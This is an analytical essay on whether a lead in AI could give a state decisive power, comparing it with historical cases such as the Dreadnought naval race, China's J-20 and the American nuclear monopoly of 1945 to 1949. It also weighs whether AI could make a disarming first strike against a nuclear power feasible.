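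An older theory holds that a country rises to the top by dominating the most important new industries of its time, such as cotton in the late eighteenth century or chemicals and electrical equipment in the late nineteenth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner as writing that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Ding rejects this theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He thinks the winner is the country whose economy most widely adopts a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses in many industries. Such a technology takes decades to spread, and a large supply of ordinary engineers helps it spread more than a few brilliant inventors do.

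The two theories predict different outcomes for Germany. By 1913 German firms made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, the most advanced branch of chemistry, and were also very strong in electrical equipment. If leading sectors determined economic leadership, Germany should have become the leading economy. Ding argues that the United States did so instead because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through many ordinary trades. American output per head in 1913 was about one and a half times Germany's.

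Bairoch's figures support Ding less strongly than this suggests, however. Between 1880 and 1913, industrial output per head grew by a factor of 3.3 in the United States and 3.4 in Germany. Germany was behind in 1913 because it had been behind in 1880, and its strength in chemicals and electricity accompanied growth as fast as America's. The United States also had more land, coal and iron, and a much larger home market. Ding's theory still does better than the older one, which can't easily explain why the country with the strongest chemical industry had lower industrial output per head than Britain.

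Neither theory explains how wealth becomes military power. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book tries to explain only how new technology made Britain the leader in productivity, not everything about its rise. In 1914 the United States was easily the world's largest manufacturer, but its army had about 100,000 men, against some 800,000 in Germany's peacetime army. It needed a political decision to start converting its industrial lead into military power, and then more than a year to do it. It entered the war in April 1917, and in 1918 its soldiers in France still fought mostly with French artillery and aircraft.

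### HMS *Dreadnought* and the naval race

Battleships involved no such delay, because they were military technology from the start. The *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906. Germany had commissioned the *Deutschland*, the first of its newest class, four months earlier.

| | *Deutschland* | *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy guns | Four 11-inch | Ten 12-inch |
| Medium guns | Fourteen 6.7-inch | None |
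| Engines | Steam pistons | Steam turbines |
| Top speed | 18 knots | 21 knots |
| Displacement | About 13,000 tons | About 18,100 tons |

Navies were learning to fight at longer ranges, where medium guns did little damage. They also got in the way, since gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, and splashes from several sizes of gun were hard to tell apart. The *Dreadnought* solved both problems by carrying only heavy guns, apart from small ones against torpedo boats. It could fire eight to one side, where an older battleship had four. Being faster, it could also choose the distance at which to fight. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, put its firepower at two to three times that of an older battleship. (They also say that speed rose from 12 knots to about 20, which overstates the change, as the *Deutschland* shows.)

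The *Dreadnought* made Britain's own fleet obsolete too. The Royal Navy had roughly twice as many modern battleships as Germany, and critics in Britain thought it foolish to throw away this advantage. But Japan and the United States were already working on ships with mostly heavy guns, so the old fleet would soon have lost its value anyway. By moving first, Britain at least began the new race ahead. Its yards were also very fast, and finished the *Dreadnought* 14 months after laying the keel.

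Germany laid down its first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, in July 1907 and commissioned it in October 1909, so Britain's lead in this type of ship was a little under three years. By then Britain had four dreadnoughts in service, along with three battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but were faster and had thinner armour. The *Nassau* still had piston engines, and German battleships did not get turbines until 1912. Gilli and Gilli estimate that Germany took three to five years to copy the whole design.

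Germany responded quickly, considering how badly it had prepared. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, opposed better ships because their cost might lose him political support. His navy had known about the all-big-gun battleship concept since 1903 but kept designing the old kind until late 1905. He had also obstructed German research on turbines. Once he changed his mind, civilian industry made up the lost time. Six inches of Krupp's armour already stopped about as much as eight inches of a British competitor's. A British company set up a turbine plant in Germany, and the German navy bought a British rangefinder to compare with its own.

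By August 1914 Britain had 20 dreadnoughts and 9 battlecruisers, and Germany had 13 and 4, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, which was slightly worse for Britain than the earlier ratio. Britain stayed ahead by spending more. In 1909, after a public scare about German shipbuilding, it decided to build eight of these ships in a single year. Germany couldn't match this for long because it also had to pay for a large army, and from 1912 fear of Russia made the army more urgent.

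Britain kept its existing command of the sea, which allowed it to blockade Germany during the war, but the *Dreadnought* won it no concessions from other countries. At Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British heavy shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones hit their targets. Gilli and Gilli conclude that the two sides' technology was about equal. Hit rates are only a partial measure of technology because they leave out the damage each shell does, and three British battlecruisers blew up that day. But Britain had 28 dreadnoughts in the battle to Germany's 16. Although the German fleet inflicted heavier losses than it suffered, it returned to port and rarely went to sea again.

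Newer ships had outclassed the *Dreadnought* within five years, and it was in dock during the battle. The only enemy vessel it ever sank was a submarine, which it rammed.

### Whether modern weapons are harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become too complex for China to copy American ones as fast as Germany copied British ones before 1914, though writers who compare the two countries often assume it can. A fighter aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so fixing one fault may cause another.

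A country that tries to copy another's weapons faces two obstacles. It now needs specialised laboratories, machine tools and engineers to use a stolen design, whereas in 1906 a good steel or engine company could switch to building warships. Much of the necessary knowledge also comes from thousands of people's trial and error, which isn't recorded in the design and which no single defector or spy can carry away. Even the country that invented a technology can lose this knowledge. When the United States needed more of a secret material for its nuclear warheads, it found that few records existed and nearly everyone who knew the process had left. It took ten years to make the material again.

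Their main evidence is the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China obtained an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China also spent about $22 billion on aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Even so, the J-20 entered service twelve years after the American F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that was easier for radar to detect. Germany had taken three years to produce its own battleship in response to the *Dreadnought*, with much less help from spies.

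Since Gilli and Gilli published this in early 2019, China has built hundreds of J-20s with improved Chinese engines. The United States stopped making F-22s in 2011 after fewer than 200. China was slow to copy the aircraft but is now ahead in numbers, which is what counted at Jutland. It is hard to judge from outside whether a J-20 is as good as an F-22, because the two have never fought.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. This is a serious gap, because before 1914 the easiest way to get a dreadnought was to order one from a foreign yard. Brazil had a British-built dreadnought in January 1910, before France, Italy or Russia had any. It ordered a second, larger one but sold it before completion to the Ottoman Empire, and Britain seized the ship in August 1914. American law forbade exporting the F-22 to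 anyone, so no American company could have sold one to China. Export laws may therefore explain some of the difference between Germany's three years and China's twelve. They can't explain all of it, since the J-20's designers struggled even with so much stolen material.

Brazil's purchase also supports Horowitz's argument. Brazil could afford the most advanced warships in the world but still ran its navy in an old and brutal way. In November 1910, within a year of the first ship's arrival, its sailors mutinied against flogging, took over the new battleships and threatened to shell Rio de Janeiro.

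Horowitz and the Gillis disagree about whether it is harder to copy a weapon or to organise a military to use it. Gilli and Gilli count Horowitz among the many scholars who think that copying a particular piece of hardware isn't very hard. The *Dreadnought* is weak evidence either way, because Germany had the money, the factories and a navy already organised around battleships, so both theories predict that it would catch up quickly. China's defeat in 1895 is better evidence for Horowitz, because China could easily buy ironclads but could not use them well. The J-20 is better evidence for Gilli and Gilli, because its engines failed even though China had plenty of money.

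AI could make it easier or harder for a follower to catch up. A stolen model, unlike stolen plans for a jet engine, works as soon as the thief has chips to run it. But Gilli and Gilli expect that building AI into weapons will make them harder to copy, because it adds still more software that has to work with the rest of the weapon. A follower might then match the leader's models within months but remain years behind in weapons that use them.

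### What the choice of cases hides

People remember the *Nemesis* because Britain won the First Opium War, and they remember the *Dreadnought* because a world war followed. Technological leads that had no major consequences are less famous, and leaving them out makes technology look more decisive than it was.

One such case happened during the Opium War. British and Indian troops had occupied Kabul in 1839. In January 1842, about 4,500 soldiers retreated from the city with some 12,000 servants and family members, and Afghan fighters and the cold destroyed almost the whole column. British troops returned that autumn, burned Kabul's bazaar and left, and the ruler Britain had overthrown took back his throne. The British forces in Afghanistan and China had many of the same weapons, but the Qing had a coast, large rivers and a canal that fed their capital, all within reach of British ships. Afghanistan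 had nothing comparable that Britain could seize to force a settlement.

Another forgotten lead belonged to France, which in 1860 put into service the *Gloire*, the first ocean-going battleship with iron armour. No wooden warship could safely fight it. Britain responded the next year with HMS *Warrior*, which was larger and faster and had an all-iron hull, and then built more such ships than France could afford. France had made Britain's wooden battle fleet obsolete, but its lead lasted only about a year because Britain had far more industry.

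## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb looked like a much bigger lead than the French ironclad, which made Britain's wooden ships useless but could not have conquered Britain. From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States alone had a weapon that could destroy a city, and few of its leaders doubted that the Soviet Union would eventually build one. If premise 3 is right that a leading state can and will exploit its lead before its rivals recover, we would expect the United States to have done so in those four years.

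### Bombs, aircraft and war plans

By August 1945 the United States had made three atomic bombs, tested one in New Mexico and dropped the other two on Japan. Production then nearly stopped. The table compares the number of bombs in each year, taken from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), with what military planners wanted.

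| Year | Bombs | Combined power, in kilotons | What planners wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 | At least 123 bombs, ideally 466 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 | First draft plans for a war with the Soviet Union |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 | Plan Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 | Plan Trojan: 133 bombs on 70 cities |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 | Plan Offtackle: about 220 bombs on more than 100 targets |

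Some reference works give higher numbers. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 bombs for the same five years. Each number is the average of the official figures for that year and the next (110, for example, is midway between 50 and 170), so these numbers probably don't come from a separate count. They look like estimates for December, whereas the official figures are for about June.

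Even the official figures overstate how ready the arsenal was. In April 1947 the United States probably had enough parts for seven complete bombs but had assembled none of them. Assembling one took about 40 men two days.

Aircraft that could carry atomic bombs were also scarce. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. The bomb was too large and heavy for an ordinary B-29, so the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built it, had to develop a special version, described in the Nuclear Museum's *Project Silverplate* (2014). At the start of 1948 about 30 of these were in service, all with one unit in New Mexico. By June 1950, after the monopoly had ended, more than 260 aircraft could carry atomic bombs.

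The crews were also out of practice. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his bombers to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned. The army air forces had also lost most of their qualified aircraft mechanics after the war, going from 350,000 when it ended to 30,000 a year later.

Hardly anyone knew how weak this force was. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the atomic energy law. He asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. Even the intelligence officers who forecast Soviet advances in a future war had not been told how many bombs the United States might drop, and they left the bombs out of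 their forecast.

### Why the bombs could not promise victory

In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked what the planned atomic attack would achieve. Six officers from the army, navy and air force answered in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a report dated 12 May 1949 (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). They assumed that every bomb in the Trojan plan would reach its target area. They also assumed a typical aiming error of 3,000 feet, which was optimistic for crews like those over Dayton.

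On these assumptions, the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Soviet industry would temporarily lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity. The Soviet government would not surrender, and most of its people would become more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would slow down only later, as fuel and equipment ran short.

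These conclusions seem less surprising given what the Soviet Union had just survived. It lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths, and Germany occupied territory where some 40 per cent of the Soviet population had lived.

The Offtackle plan of December 1949 accepted the committee's view. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, American planners expected to lose most of Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back as they had in 1944. The fragmentary Soviet evidence suggests that Soviet planners expected much the same war. Holloway concludes that neither side's planners thought the bomb alone would win a world war.

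The air force and the navy both had budgets to defend. The air force, which would drop the bombs, predicted that they would cut Soviet industrial output by half. The navy, which wanted money for a giant aircraft carrier, doubted that the bombers would reach their targets. A joint intelligence committee then found that the air force had oversimplified thin evidence. The Harmon committee is more believable than either the air force or the navy because it included officers from all three services. It still called the bomb the only means of doing serious damage quickly and wanted as many as possible.

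The shortage of bombs was partly a choice. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected production to reach seven bombs a month by December. At that rate the United States would have made 84 in 1946, but it made only seven. Worn reactors and departing scientists explain some of the difference, but a government bent on conquest would have tried much harder to keep the reactors running and the scientists employed. It would also have kept its army, which shrank by more than a million men a month in the autumn of 1945. The small stockpile shows that the United States could not have dictated terms with the forces it had, but a country in its position that had tried harder to arm itself might have been able to.

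### What the monopoly brought in negotiations

American officials hoped the bomb would give them leverage in negotiations without their having to use it. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London to negotiate the postwar settlement with the other Allied foreign ministers. He expected the Soviet delegation to be more accommodating than before, but it was more stubborn. Stalin feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite further pressure, so he adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness". The meeting ended without agreement.

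The United States also offered to give up the monopoly. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen to reassure conservative senators, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control all dangerous atomic activities and inspect for violations, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs once this system was working. Until then, it would keep them while the agency inspected Soviet factories. The Soviet government wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls agreed later.

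Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said the plan's real purpose was "to secure a veiled monopoly for the United States". According to the magazine American Scientist, Baruch was partly to blame because his changes to an earlier draft made the plan easier to reject. But better wording would probably not have saved it, because Stalin's bomb programme was already under way and each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The negotiations had effectively ended by the summer of 1947. Truman and Stalin never met after the bombing of Hiroshima, though both stayed in office for more than seven years.

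The United States used the bomb most openly in diplomacy during the Berlin crisis. In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into the western half of the city. The next month Truman sent B-29s to Europe to signal that the United States might defend it with atomic bombs, though none of these aircraft could carry one. The Western powers supplied the city by air, Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949.

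It is hard to tell how much the bombers contributed, because the airlift was succeeding anyway. They may have helped keep Stalin from attacking the airlift's planes. But the monopoly hadn't stopped him from starting the blockade, or from supporting the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet leaders both more cautious about war and less willing to compromise. It also gave Americans the confidence to promise, in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, to defend Western Europe. That was a large gain, but the treaty protected countries already outside Soviet control. The monopoly did not get the Soviet army out of Poland, Hungary or eastern Germany.

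### The case for an ultimatum

Some people thought the United States should demand much more while its monopoly lasted. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic country would let only firm allies have atomic weapons, and would destroy a rival's ability to make them before the rival became a threat. Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should order the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy their cities if they refused.

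The most famous advocate was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. He wanted an international authority, preferably a world government, to control atomic weapons, and thought Stalin would accept such an authority only under threat. Scholars still argue over whether this amounted to supporting preventive war. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) distinguishes three positions: calling for an attack outright, threatening war and expecting the Soviet Union to give in, and threatening war and expecting it to refuse.

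Russell rejected an outright attack on Russia. In a private letter of 1 September 1945 he wrote that only an American war on Russia could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. Between 1945 and 1947 he generally favoured threatening Russia with war and expected the threat to work. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that the West should invite Russia into an alliance and go to war if Russia declined, and that he was inclined to think Russia would accept. By March 1948 he gave no opinion on whether it would. In a letter that May he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", but he still supported the threat.

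Russell later gave conflicting accounts of his position. In 1953 he complained of "slanderous" reports that led people to think he supported a preventive atomic war. When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated one, he said it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it, according to The Spectator (1996). Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, thinks the charge is wrong because Russell made a conditional threat to prevent war. Perkins replied that he largely agreed and did not mind what people called the policy, as long as they described it correctly.

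Russell was willing to risk war, and he admitted in 1959 that nobody can threaten it without being prepared to have the bluff called. He thought that a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". In October 1947 the news agency N.Z.P.A. reported his warning to an audience in Amsterdam that Russian troops would occupy the western part of the Continent if war came after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs. American planners expected such an occupation even if the Soviet Union had no bombs. Their plans were secret, so Russell could not have known what they expected, but it removes one of his main reasons for risking war early.

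*Nuclear Monopoly* (Quester, 2000) sets out the argument that a preventive war fought with a few crude atomic bombs would have been far less terrible than a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. The 170 bombs that the United States had in 1949 had less than a third of the combined power of a single hydrogen bomb that it tested in 1954. The argument depends on how likely the later war was. On what we know now, a preventive war would have killed millions of people to avoid a war that has not happened. The argument was stronger in 1948, when nobody could be sure that the later war would not happen.

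### Why Truman did not try it

Quester objects to the common assumption that Americans would "of course" never have considered preventive war, and asks what deterred the United States when Stalin had no atomic bombs to retaliate with. Much of the answer is that the Soviet army, though unable to reach the United States, could have retaliated by invading Western Europe, which in effect served as a hostage.

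A B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and return, so an attack needed bases abroad, above all in Britain. This made the allies' consent important. The British could expect Soviet bombers over London soon after an attack. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman gave reporters the impression that his commander there might use the bomb. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days for reassurance.

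The influence of moral objections is harder to judge, because in the late 1940s there were also practical reasons not to attack. NSC 68, a secret review of strategy that Truman received in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In a broadcast that September, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". His behaviour in Korea suggests that he meant it. He had more than 300 atomic bombs when Chinese troops drove his army back that winter, and by Holloway's account he never seriously considered using one. But Korea had few good targets, so his restraint may also have had practical reasons.

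The government also thought it had plenty of time. Groves at first predicted that the monopoly would last 20 years, and in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assumed a ten-year lead. By 1948 most official forecasts put the first Soviet bomb in 1952 or 1953. If Truman believed these forecasts, he did not need to choose between going to war and accepting a nuclear rival before the next election.

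### Stalin's bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to build an atomic bomb and put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge. Soviet physicists had worked on a bomb during the war, but on a small scale. The project now took priority over almost everything else, even though the country's western cities were in ruins. It used large numbers of prisoners as labour.

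Spies gave the Soviet bomb program a good start. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb as a member of the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists copied that design for their first bomb because it was known to work and they feared how Beria, who oversaw the program, would react to a failure. They still had to find uranium, purify it, build reactors and extract plutonium, all on an industrial scale. Most historians think espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first Soviet bomb would have come in about 1950 or 1951, still earlier than most American forecasts.

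The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion. A CIA report dated 20 September, written without the results of the dust analysis, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Groves had relied too much on a Soviet shortage of uranium. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's best ore, but Soviet forces controlled mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany and searched hard for more at home. American forecasters also wrongly assumed that Soviet industry would be much slower than their own. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from their first working reactor to their first test, and the Soviet Union took 32. The Soviet test still came 20 months after the Soviet government's target date.

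The American advantage did not end with the Soviet test. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only three bombs, including the one it had exploded. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (winter 1988–89) shows that many officers and officials took preventive war seriously in these years because they could see the advantage slipping away. In a private memorandum of September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, but he decided against it.

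If Trachtenberg is right, the United States was in its best position to win an atomic war in the early 1950s, after it had lost the monopoly. In 1946 it had no nuclear rival but could do little with its nine bombs. Its lead in usable power therefore came about five years after its lead in capability.

### How far AI would differ

The delay might be shorter for AI. Every atomic bomb needed its own plutonium, and building one did not make the next easier to build. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. If those copies also speed up research, the leader's advantage grows while it waits. The leader then doesn't face the choice that troubled Eisenhower, because it could hold back until it was strong enough to win easily. The years 1945 to 1949 are therefore a weak guide to a lead that grows this way, but a better guide to the present American lead over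 China, which has not clearly grown.

Weapons designed by AI would still take time to build and learn to use. The mock attack on Dayton suggests that a force that looks decisive in a plan may fail if it has never practised.

The reasons for restraint might also be weaker for a leading AI power. An American president could use the atomic bomb only by killing tens of thousands of people at a time, which offended his own public and terrified his allies. If a state could instead shut down a rival's data centres or air defences with a cyberattack that killed nobody directly and was hard to trace, Truman's moral objection would have much less force, and the state would need no bases in Britain. A leader who would never bomb a city might well try this. But the main rivals of a leading AI power already have nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union during the American monopoly.

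Four years under one president provide very little evidence about what leaders will do. The United States was tired of war, answerable to voters and dependent on its allies, and its president had already ordered two atomic attacks and did not want to order a third. Nobody knows what Stalin would have done with a monopoly, and it would be rash to expect Truman's restraint from every government. But the record contradicts the stronger form of premise 3, under which a state that gains a decisive weapon uses it on its rivals as a matter of course.

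That restraint also did little to reassure Stalin. He ordered his crash programme in August 1945, before he could see how Truman would use the monopoly, and he did not slow it down when no attack came.

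## Whether an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence

Premise 4 is that nuclear arsenals would not stop a country with a large enough lead in AI. That is true only if the country could attack a nuclear power, or credibly threaten to, without suffering unacceptable nuclear damage in return.

### What has to survive a first strike

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) says the threat of such retaliation played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. A counterforce strike is an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons, and strategists call one that destroys them all a "splendid first strike".

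Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates sea water, the oceans are enormous, and navies design the boats to be quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Russia and China also put missiles on large lorries that can move between tunnels, bridges and forests. A missile in a concrete silo can't be hidden, but only a very close hit will destroy it, and its owner may launch it while the attacking missiles are still in the air, a policy called launch on warning.

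Large numbers help too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated these stockpiles for January 2025, leaving out retired warheads.

| Country | Warheads | Main ways of delivering them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | Submarines, silos, mobile launchers, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | Submarines, silos, bombers |
| China | about 600 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
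| France | 290 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines |
| India | 180 | Mobile launchers, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | 170 | Mobile launchers, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | Missiles, aircraft, probably submarines |
| North Korea | about 50 | Mostly mobile launchers |

Suppose a leader attacks a country with 600 warheads. A strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 30. If missile defences stop 80 per cent of those, 6 get through:

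$$600 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 6.$$

The warheads on China's long-range missiles are typically more than ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so six could kill millions of people. For an average of only one warhead to get through the same defences, the strike would have to destroy 99.2 per cent of the arsenal. Even then, if each warhead's fate were independent of the others, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one getting through. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent would require a strike that left the defences an average of only half a warhead to intercept.

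In practice, warheads don't survive independently, because many are carried on the same submarine. A Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles, so a strike that missed one submarine would leave at least 12 warheads, two or three of which would get through the defences. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours that a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. With that many, 40 could get through the same defences.

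Whether six is too many is a political question. Most academic theorists of deterrence think relative numbers hardly matter, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long followed damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If a leader could limit the damage that much, its threats would also become more believable. A leader's strike could therefore be imperfect, as long as it reduced retaliation to a level the leader would accept for what it hopes to gain.

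### Why AI might make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has prevented a disarming first strike against a nuclear power. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, hit silos before their missiles launched, and intercept whatever survived. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design and engineering work that makes the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors so expensive. This would require AI that can do the work of many engineers, but not superintelligence.

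Claims that a disarming strike is feasible predate advanced AI. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, whose forces had decayed since the Soviet collapse, and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian long-range weapon. In 2017 they argued that better accuracy was making such attacks even easier, and less deadly to civilians because an accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead. Pimpale expects that a future strike of this kind might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make governments more willing to consider one.

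If Lieber and Press were right in 2006, the United States then had something close to the ability premise 4 describes, but gained little from it. For example, Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008 even though Washington was trying to bring Georgia into NATO. Pimpale says in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that the 2006 model rested on several optimistic assumptions, and American presidents presumably shared that view.

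### Finding submarines and launchers

Radar satellites can sometimes detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. In clear weather, laser-equipped satellites might detect submarines down to about 200 metres. Pimpale thinks a dense network of both kinds of satellite could find submarines, and that underwater drones could then follow them. AI would help design the equipment and pick out weak signals from a noisy sea.

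OpenAI's paper on international security uses a hypothetical example, not a forecast, to show how faster scientific progress could affect nuclear deterrence. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so that by 2040 it has made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one first went on patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's life. The closest link to current research is the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make better magnetic sensors. AI has shown some promise in that search, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

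Even with faster research, a country would still have to deploy sensors to find submarines, and the same research could make submarines quieter. Winter-Levy points out that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have short endurance. Some sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them. Russia and China mostly keep their missile submarines near home, where they can protect them. They can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or build drones that imitate one. In his essay for the RAND volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon relays the idea that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could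 put them in Lake Baikal.

Mobile launchers look like an easier problem for AI. The United States collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so an AI system would have plenty of pictures to learn from. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might locate all the launchers. But even without advanced AI, a country can hang netting over its roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point explains that a state with good AI can also use it to hide launchers, for instance by slipping false images into a satellite feed. The essay predicts that AI will speed up the contest between hiding and finding without settling it.

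The side trying to find its rival's nuclear weapons has had the advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. A secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The Soviet Union built quieter submarines and in 1985 began to deploy road-mobile intercontinental missiles. A country can therefore gain an advantage that its rival may need years to remove, but the United States never trusted its own advantage enough to attack.

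Pimpale answers some of these difficulties well by pointing out that in peacetime Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in known garrisons and most of their submarines in port. An attacker that achieved complete surprise would have to find only a few submarines at sea, provided it also hit everything on land before anyone could order a launch.

### Attacks on command systems

A state with an AI lead might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American system for warning, decision and communication has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a system, and the hardest to assess. AI is already very good at finding flaws in software, as Anthropic's Mythos model showed.

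Fearon replies that nuclear powers can separate their systems more strictly from outside networks and distribute printed tables of random codes, which no hacker can read. He also notes that disabling communications would only give the attacker time, and the attacker would still have to use it to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Pimpale largely agrees and thinks hackers are more likely to confuse a warning system than to take it over.

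Some countries have also planned for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to get a launch order through if its commanders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

### Missile defence and its price

Good missile defence would make up for failures elsewhere, so Pimpale calls it the key to the whole scheme. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and he gives each a 55 per cent chance of a hit. They would stop about 20 of 30 surviving missiles if each missile carried one warhead and no decoys. With 180 interceptors, or six for each missile, one missile would get through in every four such attacks, on average.

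If each missile released ten decoys that the defence couldn't tell from the real warhead, the defence would need 1,980 interceptors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that some people expect AI-run factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, which would still make this feasible. The more serious weakness is that the calculation treats every shot as independent. If a warhead manoeuvres in a way that the first interceptor can't follow, the next five of the same design will probably miss it as well.

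Pimpale's argument about price concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out what the other adds. In his example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses any spending contest. The defender would win if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. That would take a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for the mid-2030s, which would only make the two prices equal.

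Even a tenfold fall in costs is hard to get from the company accounts Pimpale cites. At two American rocket companies, production makes up 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale thinks cheaper components would help, since an instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That is possible, but he expects these savings without any progress in robotics, which seems optimistic.

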